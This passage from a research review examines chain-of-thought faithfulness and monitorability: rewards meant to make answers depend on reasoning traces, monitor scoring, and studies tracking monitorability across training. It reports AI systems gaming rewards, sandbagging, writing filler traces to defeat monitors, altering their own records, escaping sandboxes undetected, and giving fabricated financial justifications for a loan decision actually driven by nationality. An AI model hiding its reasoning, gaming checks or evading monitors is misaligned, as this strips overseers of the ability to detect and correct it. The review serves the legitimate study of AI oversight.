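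| Second trace: probability of final answer | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The second trace scores three times as high, although it may contain no useful reasoning. The model could also raise the first trace's score by leaving out the check, so that the answer comes at the end. That would shorten the trace, and traces did get shorter in the experiment.

The bonus can outweigh a loss of accuracy. Xiao Yu and colleagues gave the truncation scores a weight of 1. A model that wrote traces of the first kind and was right 80% of the time would earn 0.94 on average, excluding the format reward, while a model that wrote traces of the second kind and was right only 65% of the time would earn 1.00.

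Xiao Yu and colleagues suggest that the models learned to rely more on guessing. This explanation fits the early-answering reward better than it fits CIR. The early-answering reward counts how often an answer forced partway through the trace differs from the final one, and a guess is likely to differ at nearly every cut. CIR compares probabilities, so a guess that is equally unlikely with half the trace and with all of it scores close to 0. A model would score higher on CIR by revealing a confident answer late.

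The planted-mistakes reward gives a bonus when an error in the trace changes the answer, so a model that notices and corrects the error loses the bonus. With this reward, the share of traces containing words such as "wait" or "actually" fell to 12%, from 18% under ordinary training. On a number puzzle, the share of steps in which the model tried out a calculation fell from 80% to 31%.

### Why the two studies differ

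The two sets of accuracy results conflict less than they seem to. Qinan Yu and colleagues tested each model only on the task it had trained on. When Xiao Yu and colleagues did the same, the truncation rewards lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. The large losses appeared only on unseen tasks, which Qinan Yu and colleagues didn't test.

The models also differed in how much reasoning they could cut. In many of Qinan Yu and colleagues' tasks, ordinary training had left Qwen with a vague plan or a single sentence. Raising CIR from there probably required writing more, and longer traces from a smaller Qwen model tended to have higher CIR. Gemma already wrote more than 1,300 tokens on average before training, so it could raise its score by cutting. It also had up to 4,096 tokens per response, while Qwen had 1,024 for its reasoning.

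The CIR reward's effect on unseen tasks also depended on the training puzzles. When Xiao Yu and colleagues trained only on Survo, the reward raised accuracy on those tasks from 39.2% with ordinary training to 43.4%. When they trained on five games, it lowered accuracy slightly, from 40.8% to 39.2%. A developer therefore can't assume that rewarding CIR won't harm a model's performance on new tasks.

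Part of the loss also came from how the researchers scaled the reward. Ranking the correct responses to each question by CIR, instead of adding the raw score, raised accuracy on unseen tasks from 34.2% to 38.4%. Adding SR to the CIR reward brought the average trace back up to 1,376 tokens and accuracy to 38.2%, but neither change was enough to match ordinary training.

### Rewarding the order of the steps

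Cutting a trace or planting an error changes the information in it, so a model can raise its score by changing how much information it provides and when. Xiao Yu and colleagues tried to avoid this by keeping every step and changing only the order. They treat each line of the trace $s$ as a step and shuffle the lines $M$ times to get $\tilde{s}^{(1)}, \dots, \tilde{s}^{(M)}$. If $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token of the model's answer, given the question and a trace, the score is

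$$F = \ell(s) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell(\tilde{s}^{(j)})$$

If a one-token answer has a probability of 0.9 after the original trace and 0.6 and 0.4 after two shuffles, $F$ is 0.61. If shuffling did not change the probability, $F$ would be 0. The researchers shuffled each trace twice, rejected shuffles that stayed too close to the original order, and excluded traces with fewer than four steps.

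They then ranked the right responses to each question by $F$ and added a bonus between −0.3 and 0.3. With three right responses, for instance, the bonuses are −0.3, 0 and 0.3. A right answer therefore always gets a higher reward than a wrong one in the same format, which limits how much accuracy the model can give up and still increase its reward. Ranking improved accuracy. Raw scores at a weight of 1 gave an average accuracy of 34.5% across five difficulty levels, below the 38.0% from ordinary training. Ranks gave 39.8% at the same weight and 41.3% at the smaller weight.

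The traces stayed almost as long as under ordinary training, and 74% of them explicitly derived the answer. The reported gain in accuracy is less certain because it comes from 100 questions for each unseen task. With 500 questions per task, the lead over ordinary training fell from 5.0 points to 1.3, while the truncation rewards still caused losses of more than eight points. In a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the scrambled-order reward led ordinary training by 3.0 points on average across the difficulty levels.

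Scrambling can also give misleading scores. If a model checks three possible answers separately, $F$ will be low because the order of the checks doesn't matter, even though the checks themselves may all matter. A trace that states its answer plainly may also score low, because the shuffled version still contains the answer. In other cases, $F$ could be high even if the model didn't use the argument. Garcia found that some models copy whatever result comes last, so moving a wrong intermediate number to the end could change their answer.

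A more basic limitation is that the score comes from a frozen copy of the starting model, so $F$ measures how much that copy, rather than the model in training, depends on the order of the steps. If the trained model had its answer from the start and wrote an orderly derivation to match, the frozen copy might still depend on the order of that derivation, and the trace would earn a high score.

### More hints acknowledged, and more hints followed

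The improvement in acknowledging hints is better evidence, because the reward didn't score it directly. With the scrambled-order reward, traces acknowledged 34.0% of the hints that changed an answer, compared with 20.2% for the untrained model, the best alternative. Under a stricter test that required the trace to name the source of the hint, the figures were 26.0% for the scrambled-order reward and 13.3% for ordinary training.

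But the model trained on scrambled order also followed wrong hints more often, in 21.8% of cases compared with 13.9% after ordinary training and 10.6% before any training. Combining these averages suggests that the models followed a hint without acknowledging it roughly 14% of the time with the scrambled-order reward, 11% with ordinary training and 8% with no training. The scrambled-order model acknowledged a larger share of the hints that changed its answers, but the number it left unacknowledged probably didn't fall.

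The model also declined fewer questions that had no answer. On one set, it declined 4.0%, compared with 7.6% after ordinary training and 11.3% before training. Xiao Yu and colleagues suggest that a model that relies more on its trace is also more likely to adopt whatever answer it has written there. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) found a similar pattern across 11 finished models. Models whose answers changed most when a step was missing tended to be more sycophantic, though with so few models the correlation of 0.53 could be chance.

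### Filtering out text written after the answer

*Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) presents a method, ProFIL, that discourages the model from continuing after it has found the answer, rather than trying to make the answer depend on the trace.

They first forced the starting model to answer after each step and marked the first point at which it gave the right answer. Every later step counted as performative. They used these labels to train a probe, then froze both the probe and a copy of the starting model. During reinforcement learning, the frozen copy reads each new response and the probe estimates how performative it is. If $\bar{p}_k$ is the average estimate for response $k$, $r_k$ its reward for a right answer, and $\tau$ the threshold, then

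$$\tilde{r}_k = \mathbf{1}[\bar{p}_k < \tau]\, r_k \qquad A_k = \mathbf{1}[\bar{p}_k < \tau]\, \frac{\tilde{r}_k - \text{mean}(\tilde{r})}{\text{std}(\tilde{r})}$$

Suppose all four responses to a question are right but one exceeds the threshold. Ordinary GRPO would get no training signal from this group because the rewards are equal. With the filter, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the three concise responses each get an advantage of +0.58. The padded response gets an advantage of 0, so it is left out of the update instead of being directly discouraged.

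Parekh and Goyal trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces. The table shows how much of the output the probe flagged as performative and how accurate the models were after training. The flagging figures are the share of responses flagged, except for ToolUse, where they are the average share of planning blocks flagged in a response.

| Test | Flagged, ordinary training | Flagged, ProFIL | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, ProFIL |
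| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 77.8% | 83.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 26.7% | 7.6% | 21.4% | 18.3% |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 52.7% | 46.8% | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| MMLU-Redux (exam questions) | 1.6% | 0.8% | 62.4% | 62.4% |

Parekh and Goyal report reductions of 11% to 100%, but the 100% is a drop from three flagged responses to none. Only the programming reduction is clearly larger than chance would explain. The low rate on MMLU-Redux is surprising, since Boppana and colleagues found a lot of performative reasoning there, though mostly in much larger models. The probe flagged a response only when it was at least 90% confident, so it may have missed milder cases.

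On LiveCodeBench, ProFIL's accuracy peaked higher during training (37% compared with 30%) but was lower in the final model. By this definition, a response that never reaches the right answer has no performative steps, so failing more often would lower the rate. That can't explain most of the change, because the final model solved about four fewer problems out of 131, while the number of flagged responses fell by about 25.

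A length penalty shortened the programming traces more than ProFIL did, but the share of them flagged rose to 37.4%. The model cut useful reasoning and kept some of the padding.

The main weakness is that the same probe filtered the training responses and measured the result. Parekh and Goyal acknowledge this circularity and offer other checks. GPT-4.1, which had no access to the probe's scores, judged 49% of programming traces faithful after ordinary training and 73% after ProFIL. When a judge compared pairs of traces blind, it found the ordinarily trained model's trace more padded 57% of the time on programming and 71% on GSM8K. These checks support the direction of the result, but the blind comparison suggests a modest effect on programming. Parekh and Goyal also ran each kind of training only once.

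Even if ProFIL works as intended, the reasoning that remains after filtering need not cause the answer. If a model had the answer before generating its first word, the filter would favour a nearly empty trace, but a reasoning requirement would still make the model write something.

### Training on disrupted traces

Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. They replaced one step of a trace with an irrelevant fact, reworded to match the model's style, and let the model continue from there. The step's score is the drop in the log-probability of the original answer $a$:

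$$s_i = \log p(a \mid q, r) - \log p(a \mid q, r^{(i)})$$

Here $r$ is the original trace and $r^{(i)}$ is the version with step $i$ replaced and everything after it rewritten. A score of 3 means the replacement made the original answer about 20 times less likely. The researchers kept traces with scores between 0.5 and 8, because the model usually ignored or corrected the planted fact in traces below that range, and traces above it were usually incoherent. They fine-tuned each model on the text after the replacement, giving higher-scoring traces more weight, and also trained it on correct final answers to protect accuracy.

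On GSM8K, an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with LIFT had an average score of 1.33 and an accuracy of 87%, compared with 0.58 and 90% for a version trained only on final answers. For a Mistral model, the figures were 1.71 and 41% with LIFT, compared with 1.16 and 50% for the answer-only version. Training the comparison models to answer without traces may have made them depend on their reasoning less than the original models did, which would make LIFT look better.

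Scores also rose on two tests that LIFT didn't train on. One cut the trace short, and the other replaced a step but left the later steps unchanged. These gains make it less likely that the models had learned a trick specific to one test, although all three tests measure a fall in the probability of the same answer.

The balance between the two training goals mattered a great deal, because dependence is easy to increase if the answers don't have to be right. Without training on correct answers, the Qwen model's dependence score on GSM8K rose to 3.14, but its accuracy fell to 39%.

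One of the paper's examples raises doubt about whether a model's answers should be made to depend more on its reasoning. The question stated that happy hardcore is a kind of dance music, that raves are upbeat and that funerals are somber, then asked whether it would be unusual to play happy hardcore at a funeral. Before LIFT, replacing a reasoning step had no effect on the model's answer. Afterwards, each replacement made the right answer about 20 times less likely. But the question already contained everything the model needed. If an irrelevant sentence can now steer it away from an obvious answer, the model has become easier to mislead, and the visible reasoning is no more necessary than before.

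### When the measure becomes the target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to optimize it. Truncation scores are useful for studying finished models partly because nobody trained those models to raise them. Once training rewards high scores, a high score could mean that the model reasons in its trace, withholds its answer, or no longer corrects mistakes.

A reward for dependence can also fail without visibly changing the traces. *Why2Speak* had Qwen3-8B decide whether an assistant should speak up in a group conversation, and gave a 30% bonus for a correct decision if cutting the trace short changed it. The bonus didn't increase this dependence. Replacing the missing text with neutral filler of the same length changed even more decisions, so the original test mostly measured the effect of disturbing the format. A model could earn the bonus by depending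 on having some text in the reasoning block, whatever it was about. Results also varied more between repeated runs with the same reward than between different rewards, which is a reason to be cautious about single-run studies.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) gives an extreme example from legal reasoning. Before training, a score meant to detect over-optimization ranged from 0.44 to 0.99 across responses. After training on a reward that used some of the same surface features, almost every response scored near 0.99 and almost every answer was wrong. *Better Call Reward* argues that a diagnostic has to be structurally independent of the training reward.

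By that standard, checking whether traces acknowledge hints is a better test of the scrambled-order reward than $F$ would be, and outside judges are a better test of ProFIL than its own probe. Basu and Chakraborty's small training experiment has no such test. They rewarded a model when removing a reasoning step changed its answer, and they report that it received more reward than models trained in other ways. This result doesn't show that its answers depended more on its reasoning.

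Researchers can also build dependence on the reasoning into the system instead of measuring it. In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) hid the question when the model answered, so the model had only the trace to work from. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 19.6% to 57.1%, and across tasks accuracy averaged within about three to four points of a version that could still see the question. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) discourages direct shortcuts from prompt to answer during training, and reports that models' use of shortcuts and reward hacking became more visible in their traces.

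Hiding the question when the model gives its final answer guarantees that the answer passes through the trace, and the model can't avoid this by choosing when to reveal the answer. But the model still sees the question while it writes the trace. It could settle on an answer at once, write it down with a plausible derivation, and then read it back. The final answer would depend completely on the trace, even though the derivation played no part in producing it.

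## How well monitors do as models reason longer and train more

A trace can help someone oversee a model even if the answer doesn't depend on it, and a trace that does decide the answer can still mislead a reader, so researchers measure directly how well monitors do. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of a model's behaviour, such as whether it is cheating. This depends on the monitor as well as the model. For example, a monitor that can't read French couldn't use a trace written in French, even if the trace contained everything relevant.

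### Three kinds of test

To score a monitor, researchers need to know what the model really did, and they can't take that from the trace. Guan and colleagues address this problem in three ways, using 13 evaluations with 24 test environments in total.

In intervention tests, researchers change something in the prompt and compare the model's answers with and without the change. They might add a line attributing one of the options to a Stanford professor, or include a patient's own guess in a list of symptoms. If the answers shift, the change must have caused it, and the monitor has to determine whether the change influenced a particular response.

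Process tests use problems with only a few known solution methods. One problem asks for the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, given how far it travels before it decays. Physicists listed three ways to solve it, each using particular results from relativity. A model that answers correctly has almost certainly used one of these methods, so the monitor should be able to find it in the trace.

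Outcome-property tests use behaviour that is visible in the result. For example, some coding tasks require a running time that is impossible to achieve. If the program passes the tests anyway, the model must have subverted them, and the monitor checks the trace for signs of this.

Process tests come closest to asking whether the trace contains the working behind the answer, although a post-hoc derivation would pass too.

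### Scoring a monitor

The main score multiplies the share of real cases that the monitor catches (the true positive rate, TPR) by the share of innocent cases that it correctly leaves alone (the true negative rate, TNR):

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

Suppose a model writes 100 programs and cheats in 10 of them. A monitor that catches 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags 9 of the other 90 scores 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. If a later version of the model cheats in 50 programs and the monitor is right at the same rates, the score is still 0.72. F1, a common alternative, would rise from 0.59 to 0.84 even though the monitor is no better. Flagging half the responses at random scores 0.25, and flagging everything scores 0.

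Intervention tests need an adjustment because a model might have given the hinted answer without the hint. Guan and colleagues describe a question with four options, where a model picks a particular option 25% of the time without a hint. When given a hint toward that option, the model follows it 80% of the time and otherwise guesses, so it picks the option 85% of the time. The hint adds 60 percentage points, so it must account for at least 0.60/0.85, or 71%, of the hinted answers. A monitor that flags 71% of them gets the maximum sensitivity score.

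This adjustment is lenient. In the example, the hint decided 94% of those answers, so a monitor could miss a quarter of the influenced responses and still get a full score. The adjustment is exact only if the model never gives the hinted answer without the hint, which is partly why Guan and colleagues recommend open-ended questions.

### Longer reasoning in finished models

Guan and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking to monitor four OpenAI models and three from other developers. Raising a model's reasoning effort, a setting that makes it reason for longer, generally made its traces easier to monitor. A monitor given only the trace also did much better than one given only the model's actions and final answer. OpenAI's models tended to be easier to monitor than the others, but this comparison is less reliable because every monitor was also an OpenAI model and might be better at interpreting related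 models.

The effort comparison keeps the model fixed and changes how much it writes, so it is good evidence that longer reasoning helps a monitor, but it doesn't show that the answers depended on the extra text. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes another experiment, in which text that couldn't have influenced the answer still helped the monitor. After a model had answered, the researchers asked it a question, such as whether it had used the hint in a meaningful way, and passed its new reasoning to the monitor. This improved monitoring, especially for models that had reasoned only briefly at first. Showing the monitor only the model's reply, without the reasoning behind it, helped less.

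Some behaviour was hard to detect even in reasoning models. Monitors did poorly on a test of whether a model sides with the user in an everyday dispute. They also missed some cases in which a model claimed to have finished a task after its tools had failed. Guan and colleagues point out that such a lie is simple enough to tell without any reasoning. This fits Korbak and colleagues' argument that reasoning traces are most informative when a task is too hard to do without them.

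A model can also produce a required trace that is useless to a monitor. To check that their tests would detect this, Guan and colleagues rewarded a model the size of o4-mini for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Its monitorability fell sharply, mainly because the traces shrank, and continued to fall after their length stabilised. Some traces consisted of a single filler word such as "Weasel", which would still satisfy a typical format reward.

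Model size affects monitorability, as does the length of the reasoning. OpenAI trained a family of models spanning a hundredfold range of pretraining compute, then gave each the same kind of reinforcement learning. At equal ability, a smaller model that reasoned for longer was often easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly. Choosing the smaller model takes more computation and slightly lowers capability, a tradeoff OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". The researchers trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend well, so the size of the tax is uncertain.

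### Monitorability during reinforcement learning

Guan and colleagues also tested early versions of two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, at several points during reinforcement learning. Average monitorability rose at the start and then stayed roughly level, apart from a notable drop midway through the Codex Max run. It mostly rose and fell with the length of the reasoning. They concluded that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability at the scale they were then using, but warned that two runs were too few to be sure.

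Monitorability fell on three of the simpler intervention tests during o3's training, although the averages don't show it. On two, the model had started to reason less. The third tested whether the model would deliberately underperform, which it had almost stopped doing, so the scores were mostly noise. When Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the datasets the following April (*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, 2026), they added a filter to make scores less sensitive to cases like this.

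Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, followed smaller models through more controlled training. They applied GRPO to Qwen3-4B and to a 1.5-billion-parameter model previously trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. They rewarded correct answers and added a format reward with a weight of 0.1, which they kept the same in every run.

They varied the training data instead, using mathematics, programming, science, and instruction-following tasks that a program could check. Most of their tests included a wrong hint in the prompt, presented as a professor's opinion, a leaked piece of grading code, or the result of unauthorised access. The monitor was a 32-billion-parameter model. The table shows the gains in g-mean², averaged over both models and three groups of test questions.

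| Training data | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Instructions only | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All except instructions | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Programming only | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics only | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science only | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement came early. The table somewhat exaggerates this because its early figure uses the best score in the first 300 steps. A lucky measurement would raise that score and make any later gain look smaller. When Qwen3-4B trained only on science, however, monitors did worse on its programming answers and on the test of deliberate underperformance.

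Training on instructions helped even when it came last. Qwen3-4B peaked at 0.54 when trained only on the other data, and at 0.64 when 600 steps of instruction training followed 600 steps on that data. The second run was also longer, at 1,200 steps compared with 800, so the additional training could explain some of the difference. Greater accuracy did not reliably mean greater monitorability, and on mathematics the two moved in opposite directions for Qwen3-4B.

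### Easier to monitor without relying more on the trace

Xiong and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' attention weights, which determine how strongly the computation at one token draws on each earlier token. As monitorability improved, the answer tokens tended to put more weight on the prompt and less on the reasoning. The reasoning tokens also put more weight on the prompt.

A model that attends more closely to the prompt could be more likely to mention a planted hint. The monitor would then do better even if the answer came straight from the prompt and the reasoning only accompanied it. Xiong and colleagues warn that this could create a "false sense of monitorability". However, attention weights are weak evidence of what a model uses, so the pattern doesn't establish that the answers had come to depend less on the reasoning.

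Xiong and colleagues also tested whether a model's answer depends on its trace by changing the trace's conclusion and checking whether the answer changed with it. For Qwen3-4B, versions that were easier to monitor also followed the altered conclusion more often on most tasks. The link was less consistent for the smaller model. Xiong and colleagues take the Qwen3-4B result as support for their monitorability scores, but a model that copies the last result it reads, as some of Garcia's did, would also follow an altered conclusion.

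### Why more room in training can have the opposite effect

Guan and colleagues found that monitors did better when models reasoned longer, but Xiong and colleagues found that monitors did worse when training allowed longer responses. Xiong and colleagues trained the smaller model for 400 steps on mathematics problems, varying either the maximum response length or the difficulty of the problems. The standard run in the table had a limit of 4,096 tokens and problems of mixed difficulty.

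| Test questions | Standard run | 6,144-token limit | 8,192-token limit | Easier problems | Harder problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Programming | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Science | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| General | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.21 |

Every version could write up to 8,192 tokens during the tests, so the differences must come from what the models had learned. When the token limit in training is tight, a rambling response may reach it before giving an answer and receive no reward, so training favours traces that get to the point. A looser limit weakens that pressure because a rambling response can still finish and be right. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the resulting reasoning is more diffuse and harder to monitor, although the models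 trained with longer limits were slightly more accurate.

Raising a finished model's reasoning effort gives it more room to write but doesn't change its parameters, so it keeps the habits it learned in training. A model could therefore learn to state the important points under a tight length limit in training, then reveal more of them when given a larger budget. By contrast, a developer who allows or rewards more text during training also changes what the model learns to write. The coding models in *Monitorability Is Trainable* differed greatly in how useful their traces were at the same length.

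Other differences between the two studies might explain part of the contrast. The results on training length come from one small model and one set of mathematics problems, and nearly all the tests used hints. The monitor was weaker than GPT-5 Thinking and could have missed a brief mention of a hint in a long trace. Nobody has yet varied both reasoning length and training length in the same large model.

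Harder training problems had a bigger effect than higher token limits. Xiong and colleagues think the model solved the hard problems too rarely for the reward to strengthen consistent ways of reasoning. They classed a problem as hard if published figures showed one to eight correct answers in 16 attempts. That rate should give GRPO a mix of successes and failures to learn from, so their explanation is convincing only if the 4,096-token limit made success much rarer than in the published figures.

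Monitors also did better on easier test questions. This is compatible with the finding that easy questions produce the most performative reasoning, because the hint tests measure whether the trace reveals the hint's influence. A trace can do that even on a question the model could have answered without writing anything. On a hard question, a model that can't find the answer may adopt the hint without mentioning it.

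### Doing more without written reasoning

A later OpenAI study, published on 10 November, was less reassuring. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) examined two indirect signs of how well monitors are likely to do. No-CoT capability is how well a model solves tasks without writing any reasoning. Controllability is how well it can shape the contents of its trace when told to. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but conclude that together they suggest models are becoming harder to monitor through their traces as developers scale them up.

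Models did better without chain-of-thought (CoT) reasoning when their base model, the version produced by pretraining, had lower perplexity. Pretraining ordinarily aims to lower perplexity, which means predicting text better, so developers can make written reasoning less necessary without trying to, before any reinforcement learning begins. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) compiles further evidence for the link and calls on all the leading companies to publish their figures. Newer models tend to improve in many ways at once, so a correlation across models can't show how much of the effect comes from perplexity.

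Some architecture changes had the same effect in OpenAI's study. draganover mentions reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers more than once. If the reports are right, this would weaken the necessity argument by Korbak and colleagues, because a looped transformer can send results back to its lower layers without writing them down.

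In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) report on their pre-release tests of leading models. They conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected.

凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a study in which AISI gave models mathematics problems and didn't let them write any working. AISI rated each problem's difficulty by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take the student about 40 minutes, while no model tested earlier had got beyond about six minutes. Both times are estimates of how long the student would need, not how long the models took.

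### Lower monitorability in new models

Concern about Astra began before AISI published its results. In early September, Constantin reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) that safety researchers believed the model was doing less of its reasoning in visible text. She noted that OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written the 2025 position paper that asked developers to report such changes. In *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), Mills described a possible trade-off in which models become safer but harder to monitor.

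OpenAI found in its own tests that Astra's reasoning was significantly less monitorable, as 凤凰网 also reports, and Google DeepMind acknowledged a decline in monitorability from earlier versions of Gemini to Gemini 4 Argon. These results differ from what Guan and colleagues found a year earlier, but they don't show that reinforcement learning is responsible. A new model usually differs from the previous one in its pretraining, architecture and training data, as well as in its amount of reinforcement learning.

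Monitoring still works. OpenAI found that its agents sometimes tried to alter their own records or weaken the monitoring of internal work, but their reasoning remained transparent when they did. METR, an independent evaluator, found no evidence that an agent had successfully tampered with its reasoning.

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability more broadly than OpenAI does, as what an overseer can learn from a system's actions, outputs and any other available evidence. In one AISI test, models tried to escape a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions and not their reasoning traces. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards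 turned off. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. For a newer model that AISI identifies only by a code name, 32% of attempts succeeded undetected. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

A monitor that reads traces should do better than this, judging by the comparison in *Monitoring Monitorability*. But that advantage will shrink if newer models' traces contain less of their reasoning.

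### Control over what the trace contains

A model that can answer without writing out its reasoning may still write an honest trace, but it is harder to monitor if it can also choose what to leave out. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that reasoning models struggled to control their traces, even when told that a monitor was reading them. Larger models had more control, but control declined as models reasoned for longer and after further post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. The decline was reassuring because it suggested that the usual way of making reasoning models more capable also made their reasoning harder to disguise.

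The November study by Pachocki and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can instead increase controllability, as can training on data written by other models. This doesn't strictly contradict the finding that reinforcement learning often lowers controllability, since the effect can vary with the conditions. The mix of training tasks might explain the difference, though neither OpenAI result establishes this. Reinforcement learning on difficult mathematics rewards a reasoning trace for helping to reach the answer and gives the model no practice at following instructions about the trace. A mix with more instruction-following might teach a habit of compliance that carries over into the reasoning. If so, the data that made models easier to monitor in the experiments by Xiong and colleagues might also make their reasoning easier to control.

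AISI found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when instructed to, which agrees with the more recent finding. The models still had difficulty doing this when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words, which agrees with the older one. AISI tested only explicit instructions, so its results show what models can do but not how often they do it unprompted.

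Some models seem to respond to being watched. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told about a monitor. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This makes scores from such tests harder to interpret, because a model that behaves differently during an evaluation may be easier or harder to monitor in ordinary use.

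### When required reasoning becomes optional

These trends suggest that a growing share of required reasoning will make little difference to the answer, because the model could have reached the same answer without writing out its reasoning. This is an inference that none of these studies tests.

The reward would also do less to favour useful reasoning. In the earlier example of a hard question, the model succeeded 80% of the time after useful reasoning and 20% after filler, which gave useful reasoning an expected advantage of +0.6 when the model wrote both equally often. Suppose a more capable model still succeeds 80% of the time after useful reasoning, but 75% after filler because it can do most of the reasoning internally. The advantage then falls to about +0.06, a tenth of what it was, even though the requirement to show reasoning hasn't changed.

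The traces might remain more useful than this implies, for two reasons. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still be more accurate when it does, which would be a reason to use the writing. It may also carry over the habit of working in writing from problems that are still too hard to solve internally. Astra's solving a 40-minute problem without writing shows that it didn't need a trace for that problem, but doesn't show that it would ignore a trace it had written.

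OpenAI's family of models with different amounts of pretraining would be a good starting point for a direct test. The researchers could train each size with and without a reasoning requirement, and check whether the larger models' answers depended less on their written reasoning. They would need to include tasks well beyond what the largest model could do without writing, since even a capable model should have to write out its working on those tasks.

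## Cases where the reasoning hid what decided the answer

Even when a model doesn't need its reasoning trace to reach an answer, the trace may still contain the real reason for that answer. Monitoring is harder when the trace omits the deciding factor or contains a different reason in its place. Researchers have seen both in models deliberately trained to behave this way and in finished models that were not.

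### Loan decisions based on nationality

In *Do models say what they learn?*, a write-up of preliminary research, the researchers knew what decided the answer because they had chosen it. They generated loan applications with random ages, incomes, jobs and nationalities, then labelled every Canadian applicant "approve" and every American "reject". They prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to act as a loan officer, judge whether the applicant was likely to repay, and write a step-by-step analysis before its recommendation.

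The researchers trained the model with GRPO. A response could earn up to 0.5 for the required tags, 0.5 for a valid recommendation and 2 for the correct one. The model therefore had to write its reasoning, although the correct recommendation depended on a single word in the application.

The model learned the rule within about 150 steps and followed it for about 99.5% of 2,000 new applicants. It never gave nationality as a reason. The word "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of responses, compared with 42.8% before training, usually in a summary of the application.

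The traces contained financial reasons instead, and these changed to suit the decision. In one test, two applications differed only in the applicant's nationality. Both men were 65 and spent $1,090 a year more than they earned. The deficit was described as a minor concern in the Canadian's trace, while the American's trace included warnings about financial strain and approaching retirement.

The researchers tested whether the recommendation depended on the trace, using 1,200 responses whose traces didn't mention nationality. They switched the nationality in the prompt, kept the trace and had the model recommend again. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. The answer therefore depended on the trace, and nationality mostly affected it by changing the financial argument there, even though the trace never mentioned nationality.

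A commenter on the post suggested that the model's answer was fixed before it started writing and that the trace only recorded it. One of the researchers then repeated the test but let the model add to its reasoning after the switch, and the share of unchanged recommendations fell to 75%. The model could sometimes recover the rule from the prompt, so it depended only partly on the trace.

The model earned no extra reward for disclosing what decided its answer. A trace that said "the applicant is Canadian, so approve" would have earned the full 3 points, the same as one that gave a financial excuse. Reinforcement learning also amplifies only behaviour that the model already produces sometimes, and a chat model trained to avoid discrimination may never write that sentence.

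The researchers found some support for this explanation when they trained the model on other rules, based on attributes such as gender, age and education. After training, the model cited an attribute slightly more often if citing it had tended to accompany correct answers before training, and slightly less often if it had tended to accompany wrong ones. With the gender rule, the share of responses that mentioned gender rose from about 75% to 98%, but the model still rarely gave gender as a reason.

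A trace can mislead even when it cites the deciding factor. When the rule was to approve only applicants who spent more than they earned, the traces discussed income constantly. One treated a $90 surplus as too small to support a loan, and another treated a $940 deficit as too small to matter. A judge reading one response at a time counted income as an acknowledged reason and missed that the model was applying it backwards.

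The experiment used one small model and had no version trained without reasoning. Such a version would probably have learned the rule just as easily. If so, requiring reasoning mainly led the model to write rationalizations for its answers.

### Redundant, incomplete and false traces

The loan task makes it easy to compare how different traces affect a monitor. In this invented example, the model rejects an American applicant who spends more than they earn.

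| Trace | What decided the answer | Content of the trace | Effect on a monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Redundant | The deficit, which the model took into account while reading the application | "Expenses exceed income, so reject" | It learns the real reason, although the model didn't need to write it |
| Incomplete | Nationality | A summary of the application, then "reject" | It learns nothing about the cause and has to judge the decision by itself |
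| False | Nationality | "Expenses exceed income, so reject" | It gets a convincing wrong reason and may accept a decision it would otherwise have questioned |

The redundant and false traces use the same words, so telling them apart requires changing the nationality and checking whether the decision changes. A redundant trace doesn't mislead a monitor, but the model could write a less accurate one next time and still be able to answer.

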